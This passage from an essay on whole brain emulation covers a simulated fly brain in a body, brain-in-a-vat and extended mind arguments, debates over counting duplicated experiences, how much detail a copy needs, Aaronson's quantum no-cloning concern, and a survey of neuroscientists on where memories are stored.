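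Walking speed depended on the devices instead. Under the walking controller, the flies moved at 11 to 14 millimetres per second with the simple force source but at about 5 with the artificial muscles. The leg motor neurons played no part in this, because signals from the connectome set the direction of movement and the controller produced the steps. Similarly, the descending neuron DNa04 could turn the flying body at about 400 degrees per second, but only the trained controller kept it in the air.

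The failure doesn't show that a fly's coordination lies outside its nervous system. Muñoz Arias gives three possible explanations for it. Synapse counts may be a poor substitute for synaptic strength. The model lacks neuromodulators, plasticity and most gap junctions. The body may also be wrong, since in free flight it lost half its rotation within about half a wingbeat, while real flies take about two. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that a substitute body disrupts reflexes less than it disrupts coordination.

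A stand-in can also produce behaviour that seems to come from the copy. Muñoz Arias rebuilt the simulation in which flies found far more odour sources with the real wiring than with shuffled connections. Flies in the rebuilt version did less well but showed the same pattern, finding 22.8 of 32 sources with the real wiring and 6.2 with the shuffled wiring. The network contributed only one number, $v$. When Muñoz Arias fixed $v$ at 1, the flies found 23.5 sources with the real wiring and 22.9 with the shuffled wiring. With the hand-written turning rule switched off, flies with the real wiring found 1.9 sources, as many as a random walk. The ability to navigate therefore came from the engineered turning rule rather than the copied wiring.

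### A brain in a vat

Some philosophers place part of the mind outside the nervous system, or even outside the body. The best-known version is the extended mind thesis of Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Thompson and Stapleton (2009), in *Making sense of sense making*, summarise it as the claim that a person's surroundings are part of their mind if the brain is linked to them in the right way. If someone relies on a phone for every appointment and address, the phone may hold part of their memory. If so, a perfect copy of their brain would lack some of what they know.

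Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, argue for a different extension: the physical basis of consciousness includes the body, because consciousness regulates the life of the whole organism. They start from an old thought experiment in which a brain floats in a vat while a supercomputer stimulates its nerves. Many philosophers take it to show that a brain without a body could have the same experiences as an ordinary person. Thompson and Cosmelli ask what the vat would have to do to make this possible.

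First, it would have to keep the brain alive. Neurons need more blood within moments of becoming active, so the supply has to follow local activity throughout the brain. Much of that activity starts in the brain itself, so the supply couldn't run on a schedule set from outside. The pumps, filters and chemical supplies would have to respond to the brain continuously, and the brain would have to help control them, as it does in a body.

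The vat would also have to supply experiences. Each time the brain tried to move its eyes, the signals in the optic nerve would have to change to match. There are far too many possible series of movements to store the right response to each. The best solution, and probably the only one, is to give the brain real sensors and moving parts that it controls. The vat would then sustain itself and deal with its surroundings through its own senses and movements, which is what Thompson and Cosmelli mean by a body, whether or not it is made of flesh.

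The philosopher Ned Block would reply that this confuses what causes an experience with what makes it up. In his view, a body may be needed to bring about the right brain activity, but if the same activity arose by chance in a brain floating in space, the experience would occur too. Thompson and Cosmelli answer that such a brain would not have experiences, just as a stomach on its own, going through the motions of digestion, would not be digesting. This comparison will persuade only people who already think experience is something a whole organism does.

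Their other, more modest answer is that nobody can hold a brain's activity constant while taking away the body, so science can't explain consciousness by studying the brain on its own. They accept that brain activity may still determine what an experience is like. If it does, a copy needs a body only to produce the right activity.

Clark's more specific argument for leaving the body out is that conscious experience may depend on groups of neurons firing together to within a millisecond, while the body passes on only slower signals. The body would then influence experience without being part of it. Thompson and Cosmelli object that light gets through the eye much faster than neurons build up coordinated activity, so the body isn't the slow part. They add that being awake is a slow background state that fast activity doesn't explain.

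Most people who hope to copy a brain want to run it as software, which needs no blood or oxygen. This makes the first half of the vat argument much weaker, although a program would still have to imitate the effects of hormones and other signals from the body. The second half still applies, because a simulated brain also needs input that changes when it acts.

### Mandelbaum's reply

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, who is sceptical about copying minds for other reasons, argues in *Everything and More* that theories of embodied and extended minds restrict a copy's surroundings, not the hardware it runs on. He says that once someone had made a full functional copy of a brain, adding equivalents of senses, muscles and a few objects would be "a small roadblock at most".

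The extended mind thesis adds to the list of things to copy without making any of them impossible to copy. If a person's phone holds part of their memory, the copiers can copy the phone too, and its contents are far easier to copy than a brain. They do have to copy that particular phone, since a new one would have none of the memories.

The cyborg fly doesn't prove Mandelbaum wrong, even though adding a body turned out to be hard. He assumes that the copy of the brain already works, and the fly's nervous system was only an approximation. The experiment does suggest a practical problem with his order of work. Researchers need a good version of either the brain or the body before they can easily tell whether the other is faulty.

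His reply only partly answers Thompson and Cosmelli. It deals with their demand for senses and movement. But if consciousness requires a system that keeps itself alive, a program on an ordinary computer may not qualify, whatever simulated world surrounds it. Brinz's distinction between simulating and duplicating applies here, since a simulated body regulates a simulated temperature and isn't itself at risk of dying. This requirement would restrict the choice of hardware after all. Thompson and Cosmelli give reasons to think that brain and body are hard to separate in animals, but they don't show that anything conscious must keep itself alive.

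### Two identical brains

If a copy succeeds and the original survives, there is also a boundary between the two. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether, when two brains are in exactly the same conscious state, there are two experiences (a view he calls Duplication) or only one, with two physical bases (Unification). He leaves aside whether there are one or two *persons*.

Bostrom defends Duplication mainly by considering what would follow if it were false. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. Under Unification, the copy would add no pain, so pain would be no reason not to make it. The problem is greater if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks likely. Chance would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, so every possible pain would already exist, and under Unification nobody could cause a new one.

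Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation. Almost everyone who measures the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang gets about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, but in an infinite universe, some observers get 3.1 by mistake. We trust our reading because mistakes are rare. But if identical experiences count only once, each possible experience of reading 3.1 counts as much as each possible experience of reading 2.7, so mistakes are no longer rare.

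Asking which answer has better moral consequences is an unusual way to settle how many experiences exist. Bostrom justifies this by arguing that the question would otherwise be merely verbal, and that its consequences are part of what gives it meaning. A defender of Unification could look for another explanation of why torture is wrong or why evidence works, though Bostrom expects such an explanation to be less natural.

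### Exchanging quarters of two brains

Bostrom could find only one defence of Unification, by Arnold Zuboff. In *One Self*, Zuboff imagines your brain and a perfect duplicate at opposite ends of an operating table, both receiving the same stimulation. A scientist instantly swaps a quarter of your brain with the matching quarter of the duplicate.

After the scientist exchanges the first quarter of the two brains, it doesn't seem that you, or even a quarter of you, have moved to the other end of the table. The scientist then exchanges the second, third and fourth quarters, and each exchange seems as harmless as the first. At the end, all the matter from the left is on the right and vice versa. Yet if the scientist had picked up the two brains and swapped them, you would surely have moved. The two procedures differ only in their history, not their result, and Zuboff finds it implausible that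 history alone could decide where you are. He concludes that there was only one subject and one experience all along, present in both brains.

Zuboff compares an experience to a novel. A shop with two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* has one novel and one character called Huck. Swapping the first halves of the two copies changes the copies but not the novel, and burning one copy leaves the novel in the shop.

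Bostrom replies that two streams of experience exist throughout the exchange, one for each working brain. At the end, people can say that the brains have changed places or that they have stayed put and traded their matter, but the number of experiences is the same either way. This seems right. If two orchestras play the same symphony in two halls and swap players section by section, it may become unclear which orchestra is which, but there are always two performances. The exchange is a problem for the idea that a subject must always be in one definite place, but it doesn't count against there being two experiences.

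Zuboff also argues from probability. If you walk into a room and find a thousand coins all showing heads, it is much more likely that they have heads on both sides than that they are fair. Similarly, on the ordinary view, your existence required a particular sperm to reach a particular egg, and the same for each of your ancestors, which is extremely unlikely. If any conscious being would have been you, no luck was needed. But this assumes that you were waiting to exist before the event, so that it could count as lucky for you. Someone who thinks that there was no "you" until that egg was fertilised will say that all that happened is that an unlikely person was born, as happens at every birth.

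### Fractions of an experience

If two brains have two experiences, there must be some point at which copying adds the second. Bostrom looks for it by assuming that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and then splitting the computer in two. Each wire goes through four stages:

1. Signals run along the wire as usual.
2. Someone imagines a plane dividing the wire lengthwise. By chance, no current crosses it.
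3. They slide a thin sheet of insulation into that plane.
4. They pull the two halves apart and adjust the power supply.

Once every part of the computer has been split into two insulated halves, there are two computers. Imagining a plane through the parts can't create a mind, and moving the insulated halves apart shouldn't either, so Bostrom places the change at the step where the halves are insulated from each other. Before that step, current would have flowed around a blockage in one half by crossing into the other. Afterwards, each half would respond separately. There are therefore two minds because each would carry on independently if the other changed, regardless of the distance between them.

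The splitting can also be partial. If someone duplicates each component but rejoins the signals after every one, there is no second experience, since a single logic gate is far too simple to have one. As the separate stretches get longer, one of them may be large enough to support an experience. In that case, part of the experience exists twice and the rest once.

Bostrom imagines a computer built from unreliable AND gates, each of which gives the correct output with a probability of 0.99. Even a program of 1,000 steps would run correctly only about once in 23,000 attempts. But suppose a long program that would normally produce an experience goes through exactly the right states by luck.

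At a reliability of 1, the computer runs the program and has the experience. At 0.5, the gates' outputs are random, and a correct run matches the program only by accident. Bostrom finds it implausible that the experience disappears at some exact reliability in between. The experience also can't lose one part after another, because all the gates are equally unreliable. He suggests that the *amount* of experience declines, so that a run might contain 0.85 of an experience, which would feel exactly the same as a full one. If the experience were painful, there would be less pain only in the sense that there is less when one person is in pain than when two people are in the same pain.

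Synapses are unreliable too. This doesn't mean that people have fractional experiences, because randomness may be part of how a brain normally works rather than a departure from a program it is meant to run. But a digital copy that treated every neurotransmitter release as certain would differ from the original in this respect, even if the two happened to go through the same states.

Bostrom uses fractional experience to criticise Chalmers's replacement argument, which relies on the implausibility of Joe failing to notice his experience fading. If only the quantity of his experience falls, Joe has nothing to notice. This is a gap in the argument, but a critic still has to explain why silicon would lower the quantity. In Bostrom's examples, unreliable components lower it, but Chalmers's chips work perfectly.

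### Counting subjects

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, argue for a similar conclusion, that the number of conscious subjects needn't be a definite whole number, without assuming that computers can be conscious. They use "subject" to mean a bundle of experiences that someone has together, such as the warmth of tea, the taste of a cake and a childhood memory.

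If surgeons joined two conscious brains one nerve connection at a time until they formed a single mind, the number of conscious subjects would go from two to one. Either the number would drop at one particular connection, or there would be a stage when it was somewhere between two and one. A sudden drop would be surprising, because each connection makes only a tiny difference to how the brains work. The same reasoning suggests that an embryo gradually becoming a conscious baby passes through a stage between zero subjects and one.

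Schwitzgebel and Nelson distinguish two kinds of in-between stage. The number of subjects may be *indeterminate*, with no fact about whether there is one or two, or *intermediate*, with a definite value such as 0.36. They don't choose between these, and they admit that it isn't obvious what would make the number 0.8 instead of some other fraction. For larger numbers, an intermediate value can mislead. If a system were somewhere between one subject and 201, calling it 101 subjects would wrongly suggest a crowd of 101 ordinary people.

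They also describe how two bundles might overlap. If two brains share a bit of tissue and one faint sound, but each has a million experiences of its own, they are plausibly two subjects. If they share a million experiences and differ only in whether they see a green dot or a red one, they are plausibly one slightly divided subject. Brains that moved gradually from the first condition to the second would pass through a stage where they were clearly neither two subjects nor one.

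Many people find this inconceivable, because any experience they imagine is either there or not, and either joined to their other experiences or separate. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the test is unfair because it asks people to picture, within one unified experience, what it is like for experiences not to be unified. Failing to imagine such minds doesn't rule them out, just as failing to imagine a bat's echolocation doesn't rule out bats. This reply removes an objection, but the positive case still depends on consciousness having a gradual physical basis. They note that one prominent account, integrated information theory, always gives a whole number of minds, but lets tiny physical differences change that number suddenly.

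### The premise that divides them

Zuboff treats an experience as a type, like a novel. Two and a half copies of *Huckleberry Finn* are still one novel, so on this view the number of experiences doesn't depend on how many brains there are or how far they have separated. Bostrom treats an experience as an occurrence, like a performance, which happens wherever a suitable physical process happens. Schwitzgebel and Nelson also count occurrences. Physical processes can be partly separate or only just adequate, so anyone who counts this way has to consider fractional numbers of experiences.

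The exchange of brain quarters doesn't settle which premise is right, because the examples of the novel and the orchestras are both consistent with it. Duplication has more believable consequences, particularly for the brain in pain, and that is a reason to prefer it.

The two views would soon give the same count of experiences for a copy of a living brain. Synapses release transmitter at random, so the states of the copy and the original would differ almost at once, even in identical rooms. Under unification, experiences count as one only if they are identical, so there would then be two. (Zuboff would still count a single subject, because he argues that all conscious beings are the same person.) The views would keep disagreeing only if the copies stayed in exactly the same state, as two reliable computers would if they ran the same simulated brain in the same simulated world.

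## How exact a copy has to be

A reasonable standard is that a copy match the original down to some level of detail, below which differences no longer affect what the copy is meant to preserve. It makes no sense to require the copy to fire every spike the original would have fired, because its state would differ from the original's almost at once.

A program that lets a PC play Nintendo games has to reproduce the console's operations on bits, but it can ignore the console's circuits and the quality of its silicon. Carboncopies Foundation's *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5* uses this example to introduce the question of what level of detail a copy of a brain has to reproduce.

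### Levels of emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists eleven levels at which someone could simulate a brain. They adapted the list from one that John Fiala presented at a workshop in 2007.

| Level | What the simulation represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information and how the mind processes it |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole regions, connected as is typical of the species |
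| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Also spikes and the changing states of synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents, voltages and modulation |
| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules |
| 7. Proteome | Also concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
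| 8. States of protein complexes | Also how proteins fit together |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where in the cell they are |
| 10. Single molecules | Also the position and random behaviour of each molecule |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

A wiring map doesn't match any level on the list. It has far more detail than level 2, but it doesn't include activity, which even level 3 requires. Shiu's simulation of the fly brain is close to level 4, except that its synapses never change.

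The computing power needed rises steeply towards the bottom of the table, so choosing the lowest level just to be safe doesn't work. The upper levels need less computing power but more understanding. Physicists know how molecules move, but nobody can yet write down the rules by which whole brain regions process information.

In an informal poll, most people at the workshop thought levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more optimistic about higher-level models, and two thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9. Fiala thought capturing an individual brain would take at least level 4 and probably level 6 or lower. Randal Koene, who also attended, later criticised the roadmap in MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014) for concentrating on how to collect structural data. Koene thought it neglected system identification, the problem of working out what an unknown system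 does, and that this problem must be solved before anyone can settle the right level of detail.

### Scale separation

A cut-off exists if large, slow processes don't depend on the details of small, fast ones. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Physicists can predict how a laser's light grows and fades without following each atom, but to predict the large swirls in a turbulent fluid, they have to simulate the small ones too. The roadmap assumes that brains have scale separation, and accepts that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if they don't.

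One reason for doubt is that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses. Decisions can therefore depend on single neurons, but they may not depend on anything smaller, so the cut-off could still be just below the level of the neuron.

*Is the mind a program?* requires a suitable level of description to be causally closed, meaning that someone who knows the brain's present state at that level can predict its later states at the same level, without any finer detail. Two of the connections described earlier, A and C, have the same mean strength but respond differently to a second spike, so mean strength is not causally closed. In the simple model of those connections, a description that also includes the release probability, the effect of each packet and the number of packets left is closed, without anyone needing to know which molecule opened which vesicle.

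Researchers could look for the brain's cut-off in the same way, by finding pairs of cells or circuits that match at some level of detail and checking whether the two keep behaving alike. If they diverge by more than chance would explain, that level leaves out something that affects their behavior.

A copy only has to predict how likely the original brain is to do each thing it might do. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences between two starting states grow quickly. If an error of one part in a million doubled every 10 milliseconds, it would be as large as the signal itself after a fifth of a second. They suggest accepting a copy whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, because it will do something the original might also have done.

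They also set different standards for different goals. A "species generic" emulation has to behave and learn like a typical member of its species. An "individual" emulation has to keep most of one brain's memories and skills, and its activity has to resemble that brain's more than any other's. The resemblance requirement is quite lax, since a copy with many errors could meet it if other brains differed from the original even more. They list having a mind and being the same person as separate criteria, and say it isn't obvious whether meeting the other criteria would guarantee these two.

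### The argument from drift

Natural changes in the brain seem to offer a simple standard for how exact a copy has to be. The cortical synapses of the caged mice mentioned earlier changed in size by 44 percent on average. Human synapses presumably change too, yet people keep their memories and remain the same people. One could conclude that a copy with errors of the same size would also be the same person.

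This is a good argument against demanding a perfect copy, but it allows too much error, partly because drift may not affect all synapses equally. Suppose a tenth of the synapses hold a memory and change by only 5 percent, while the rest change by 50 percent. The average change is 45.5 percent. A copy with errors of that size everywhere would alter the synapses that hold the memory about nine times as much as drift does.

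Neuroscientists disagree about whether memories depend on such a stable set. According to The Transmitter's *What makes memories last*, molecular neuroscientists tend to think of storage as particular strengthened synapses, while systems neuroscientists think of information as computations that circuits perform. On the second view, a memory could survive even if all its synapses drifted, as long as the circuit still performed the right computation.

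Drift also happens gradually, which gives the brain a chance to correct it. Suppose that each day pushes a synapse 10 percent further from its proper strength, and that brain activity each night removes half of the accumulated error. The pushes add up to 3,650 percent over a year, but the error never exceeds 20 percent, so someone who gets through that year has only had to tolerate an error of that size.

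It is uncertain whether activity corrects drift in this way. If it does, the correction presumably depends on the rest of the circuit being roughly right. Copying introduces its errors all at once, so the activity that would have corrected them may itself be wrong.

The third difference is that copying errors can all be in the same direction. Suppose a neuron receives 100 active inputs of 0.1 millivolts each and fires when they add up to 8 millivolts.

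| Error in the copy | Total input | Does the neuron fire? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 mV | Yes |
| Each input wrong by about 40%, independently | About 9.6 to 10.4 mV | Yes |
| Every input 40% too weak | 6 mV | No |

The independent errors mostly cancel, but the shared error stops the cell from firing. Shared errors are a realistic danger. A copier who learned to estimate synaptic strength from anatomy using brain slices kept in fluid with too much calcium could make every synapse too strong. The two-neuron loop with weights of 0.8 becomes unstable if both weights are more than 25 percent too high.

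Homeostatic scaling might let a copy recover from a uniform error, but it can't restore differences that the copier has erased. In the connections that Hardingham and colleagues measured, release probabilities ranged from 0.12 to 0.91. If the scan lost these values and the copier set them all to 0.5, the least reliable connections would become four times too strong, the most reliable would lose almost half their strength, and the connections would no longer differ as they should in how they respond to bursts. Ordinary drift, by contrast, leaves the overall spread of synapse sizes much the same.

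*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) notes that patients keep long-term memories through operations in which surgeons cool the body, stop the circulation and let the brain's electrical activity cease. A copy therefore doesn't need the momentary voltages of every neuron to preserve those memories. The paper also describes an experiment in which the dendritic spines of mature hippocampal neurons disappeared in the cold and grew back in the same places when the cells warmed up. Something in the cooled tissue must have specified where the spines would grow back, and anyone copying the tissue from a scan made while they were missing would have to know what that was.

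The argument from drift supports only the narrower claim that small independent errors are probably harmless. If the brain controls the size of a synapse only to within 12 to 17 percent, the typical difference between the paired synapses Bartol measured, then measuring it to within 1 percent would add nothing useful.

### Mandelbaum on consciousness and detail

A copy may need less detail to keep a person's memories than to keep their experiences. Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More* that how much detail a copy needs depends on which theory of consciousness is true, and compares three such theories.

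According to the higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when the person has another thought about it. According to the global workspace theory, it is conscious when it is available to many other processes, such as reasoning and speech. Both define consciousness by what a state does, so a copy made of a different material could be conscious. According to the biological theory, which Ned Block defends, consciousness comes from the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms, so a copy without that mechanism would have no experiences, however well it matched the original's functional organisation.

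Block's main evidence is an experiment in which people briefly see twelve letters in three rows of four. If a cue then points to one row, they can report three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can report only three or four letters in total. Block infers that people consciously see all twelve letters but have access to only a few, so being conscious can't be the same as being available for report. A workspace theorist could answer that every letter was available, but not all at once. Even if Block is right, the result counts only against theories that tie consciousness to access, and doesn't show that consciousness needs living cells.

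Mandelbaum's other evidence is about what a wiring map omits. Neuromodulators can make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts, and they can switch a whole circuit on or off. In the worm, they can affect every neuron and synapse. Levels of testosterone, cortisol and serotonin help predict aggression. Drugs can put people to sleep, calm them or make them hallucinate, probably without changing any connections. Mandelbaum concludes that anyone who accepts this evidence has to choose between the biological theory and what he calls subneural functionalism, the view that parts smaller than neurons carry out the functions that make up a mind.

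The evidence against a copy made from wiring alone is strong. It supports the biological theory much less strongly, because a simulation can include a drug's concentration and its effect on each receptor. Mandelbaum accepts that subneural functionalism would explain the same facts, but thinks emulation would then be much further off, since the relevant parts might be "far below" the neuron. The examples don't suggest that they are. Drugs and hormones act mainly through concentrations, receptors and ion channels, which belong to levels 5 and 6, or perhaps 7 if the drugs or hormones change which genes are active. The workshop had already chosen levels 4 to 6.

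The drugs also show that not everything missing from the wiring is essential to a person. Someone who takes a sedative is still the same person and becomes lively again when it wears off. A copy could therefore start with the wrong levels of dopamine or cortisol, as long as it had the mechanisms that correct them. Without those mechanisms, as Mandelbaum says, a copy of an energetic person could turn out permanently sluggish.

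Mandelbaum adds that a copy without feelings might not work as an intelligent agent either. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, and many philosophers think that nothing can have beliefs without desires. If so, unfeeling copies would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to motivate. But a copy that reproduces all the effects of desire will pursue goals whether or not it feels anything. He may be right that this wouldn't be real desire, but someone who wanted the copy only for its work would have little reason to care.

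### Aaronson's digital layer

The lowest level in the table raises a different problem, because it may be physically impossible to copy. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, asks whether the brain has a "clean digital abstraction layer". This is a description of the brain that meets three conditions:

1. An outside observer could in principle obtain it without destroying the brain.
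2. It predicts very accurately what the brain will do, given what happens around it.
3. Any quantum uncertainty appears in it only as random noise with known statistics.

A Geiger counter has such a layer. Two counters of the same design, pointed at identical sources, click at different moments, but their clicks have the same statistics. Aaronson regards it as an open question whether brains have such a layer. A copy of a brain might need the states of individual ion channels as well as the wiring, the synaptic strengths and the rough levels of neurotransmitters.

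If it did, the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics could make copying impossible. The simplest quantum system, a qubit, can be in a combination of two states, written $\alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle$. Suppose a machine turns a 0 into two 0s and a 1 into two 1s. Because quantum mechanics is linear, the machine must turn the combination into

$$\alpha|00\rangle + \beta|11\rangle$$

Two real copies of the qubit would instead be in the state

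$$\alpha^2|00\rangle + \alpha\beta|01\rangle + \alpha\beta|10\rangle + \beta^2|11\rangle$$

These are the same only if $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is zero. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the machine's qubits always match when measured, but real copies would differ half the time. A destructive scan doesn't help, because measuring a qubit gives a single 0 or 1 and erases the rest of the information about $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Quantum teleportation can move an unknown state to another place, but it destroys the original.

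If the brain has a clean digital layer, everything a copier needs is ordinary information, which can be copied any number of times, so the no-cloning theorem doesn't matter. Quantum randomness alone doesn't prevent copying either, since a copy could have its own randomness with the same odds. The theorem matters only if unknown quantum states influence behaviour in a way that prevents an observer from working out even the odds.

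Aaronson's longer essay, *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), describes how that could happen. Some quantum states might have survived from the early universe without passing through any larger object that an observer could have measured instead. A photon in such a state might disturb a few molecules near a neuron's sodium channel, which might open the channel and make the neuron fire. For the idea to work, the disturbance would have to grow quickly enough to affect decisions. It would also have to leave no other large traces, because an observer could learn about the photon from them.

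The leftover radiation from the Big Bang is a possible source of such photons. But it dates from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, so the quantum states would have had to survive until then. It would also be odd if people became predictable whenever they were in a deep mine, where rock blocks the radiation. Aaronson says he is sceptical of the whole picture. It attracts him because it would prevent the puzzles that arise when several copies of one person exist, but he admits that wanting to avoid puzzles is not evidence about physics.

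### Replies to Aaronson

In the interview *Scott Aaronson on the Relevance of Quantum Mechanics to Brain Preservation*, Cerullo (2016) objected that neuroscience suggests memory and personality are stored in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. That would make them ordinary information, more like a film on a Blu-ray disc than a qubit. Aaronson acknowledged that he didn't know whether this was right, and asked whether it was obvious that everything else in the brain was noise that a copier could safely ignore.

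Craig Gidney, who writes about quantum computing, objects that a quantum state can't stay hidden if it matters to who someone is, because it must at some point affect their behaviour, which reveals something about the state. Gidney (2016), in *Gradually Copying a Quantum Brain*, imagines moving the brain's important qubits into a quantum computer and running the brain there. A second, ordinary computer tracks what the results reveal about the qubits. Eventually its record of their state is accurate enough to make copies, and anything that hasn't shown up after a month probably doesn't affect who the person is very much.

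Gidney names two cases in which this would fail. One is a brain with many important qubits. For just 40 of them, the ordinary computer would have to store a table with $2^{40}$ rows and as many columns, or about $10^{24}$ numbers. The other is a brain that keeps taking in new unknown states from outside, so that the computer never catches up. Aaronson's photons could have this effect, but because they come from outside, they seem more like part of a person's surroundings than part of the person. A copy would receive its own photons and then differ from the original much as two people differ when they see different things.

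Another reply is that the exact quantum state of a brain changes constantly, so if a person depended on it, nobody would survive from one moment to the next. Aaronson answers that surviving through time differs from being copied. A person's earlier and later selves belong to a single chain of causes and can never meet, whereas two copies could have a conversation. This answer is fair for identity but weaker for memory and character. Those last for years, while the quantum states in a warm brain are short-lived, so they are unlikely to be stored in those states.

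Aaronson thinks the evidence that the brain stores information classically is overwhelming. He told Cerullo that a copy without the hidden quantum states could behave like the original in most situations and fool many people who knew the original. So even if he is right about everything else, the no-cloning theorem would rule out only a copy that matched the original in every situation, which most reasons for wanting a copy don't require.

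### A survey of neuroscientists

No experiment has yet found the brain's cut-off, so Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists where they thought it was for memory. Between August and October 2024, they emailed experts on engrams (the physical traces of memories) and people listed in the abstracts of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. They received 312 responses, 230 of them complete.

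| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Could someone in principle read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain, including its molecules? | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| Are long-term memories stored mainly in connections and synaptic strengths, and not in molecular or subcellular details? | 70.5% agreed |
| Would an ideally preserved brain contain enough information to decode at least some memories? | Median probability 41% |
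| Could someone build an emulation with the animal's memories from its preserved brain and recordings from other animals? | Median probability 40% |
| Could they do it with recordings from the same animal as well? | Median probability 62% |

The second answer is about both wiring and strengths, so it doesn't support copying a memory from the wiring alone. The last two answers suggest that neuroscientists expect recordings from the animal itself to provide important information that its preserved structure might not.

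Most respondents thought a copier could ignore the atomic details of molecules, and most thought it would have to measure structures about 500 nanometres across, but they agreed little about where between those scales the cut-off lies. More than half said that reading a memory would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. This need not conflict with the 70.5 percent, because a memory could be stored in synaptic strengths that can be read only by looking at molecules such as receptors.

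The median of 41 percent is also misleading, because relatively few respondents gave answers near the middle. Their estimates of the chance of decoding memories from a preserved brain had two peaks, one near 10 percent and the other near 75. The engram experts gave a lower median than the others, 30 percent against 50, but there were so few of them that the difference could be due to chance. People who rated themselves as more expert on memory did not give clearly different answers.

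The survey measures only the opinions of those who replied, who were 12.1 percent of the engram experts and 7.3 percent of the conference group. Some respondents who agreed that memories are stored in synapses added that this was "wild speculation". An earlier review, *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019), found that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses in storing memories, but that conclusive evidence is still missing.

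### Architecture and weights

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone thinks a brain's architecture matters more than its weights. Architecture here can include the types of neurons, the way they typically connect and the rules by which they learn. The weights are the strengths of one animal's synapses.

A species-generic emulation could plausibly start with only rough synaptic strengths. Animals of the same species have different synaptic strengths and still walk, eat and learn. A simulated brain with the right architecture could begin with rough weights and improve them through experience, as a young animal does. Lappalainen's models of the fly's visual system similarly needed training before they detected the direction of motion well. But a newborn animal can do many things without practice, so some of its weights, or at least their signs and rough sizes, have to be right from the start.

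Marblestone's view also suits research on how brains work in general. A researcher studying how flies learn to avoid a smell needs the circuit that does the learning, but hardly needs to know which smell a particular fly has learned to avoid.

Copying the architecture alone is not enough to copy an individual. Two flies can have the same architecture even if only one has learned to avoid a smell, and a copy of that fly with the right architecture but the wrong weights might approach the smell. A copy of a person made this way would have a human brain that could learn a language and form memories, but it would not have that person's memories.
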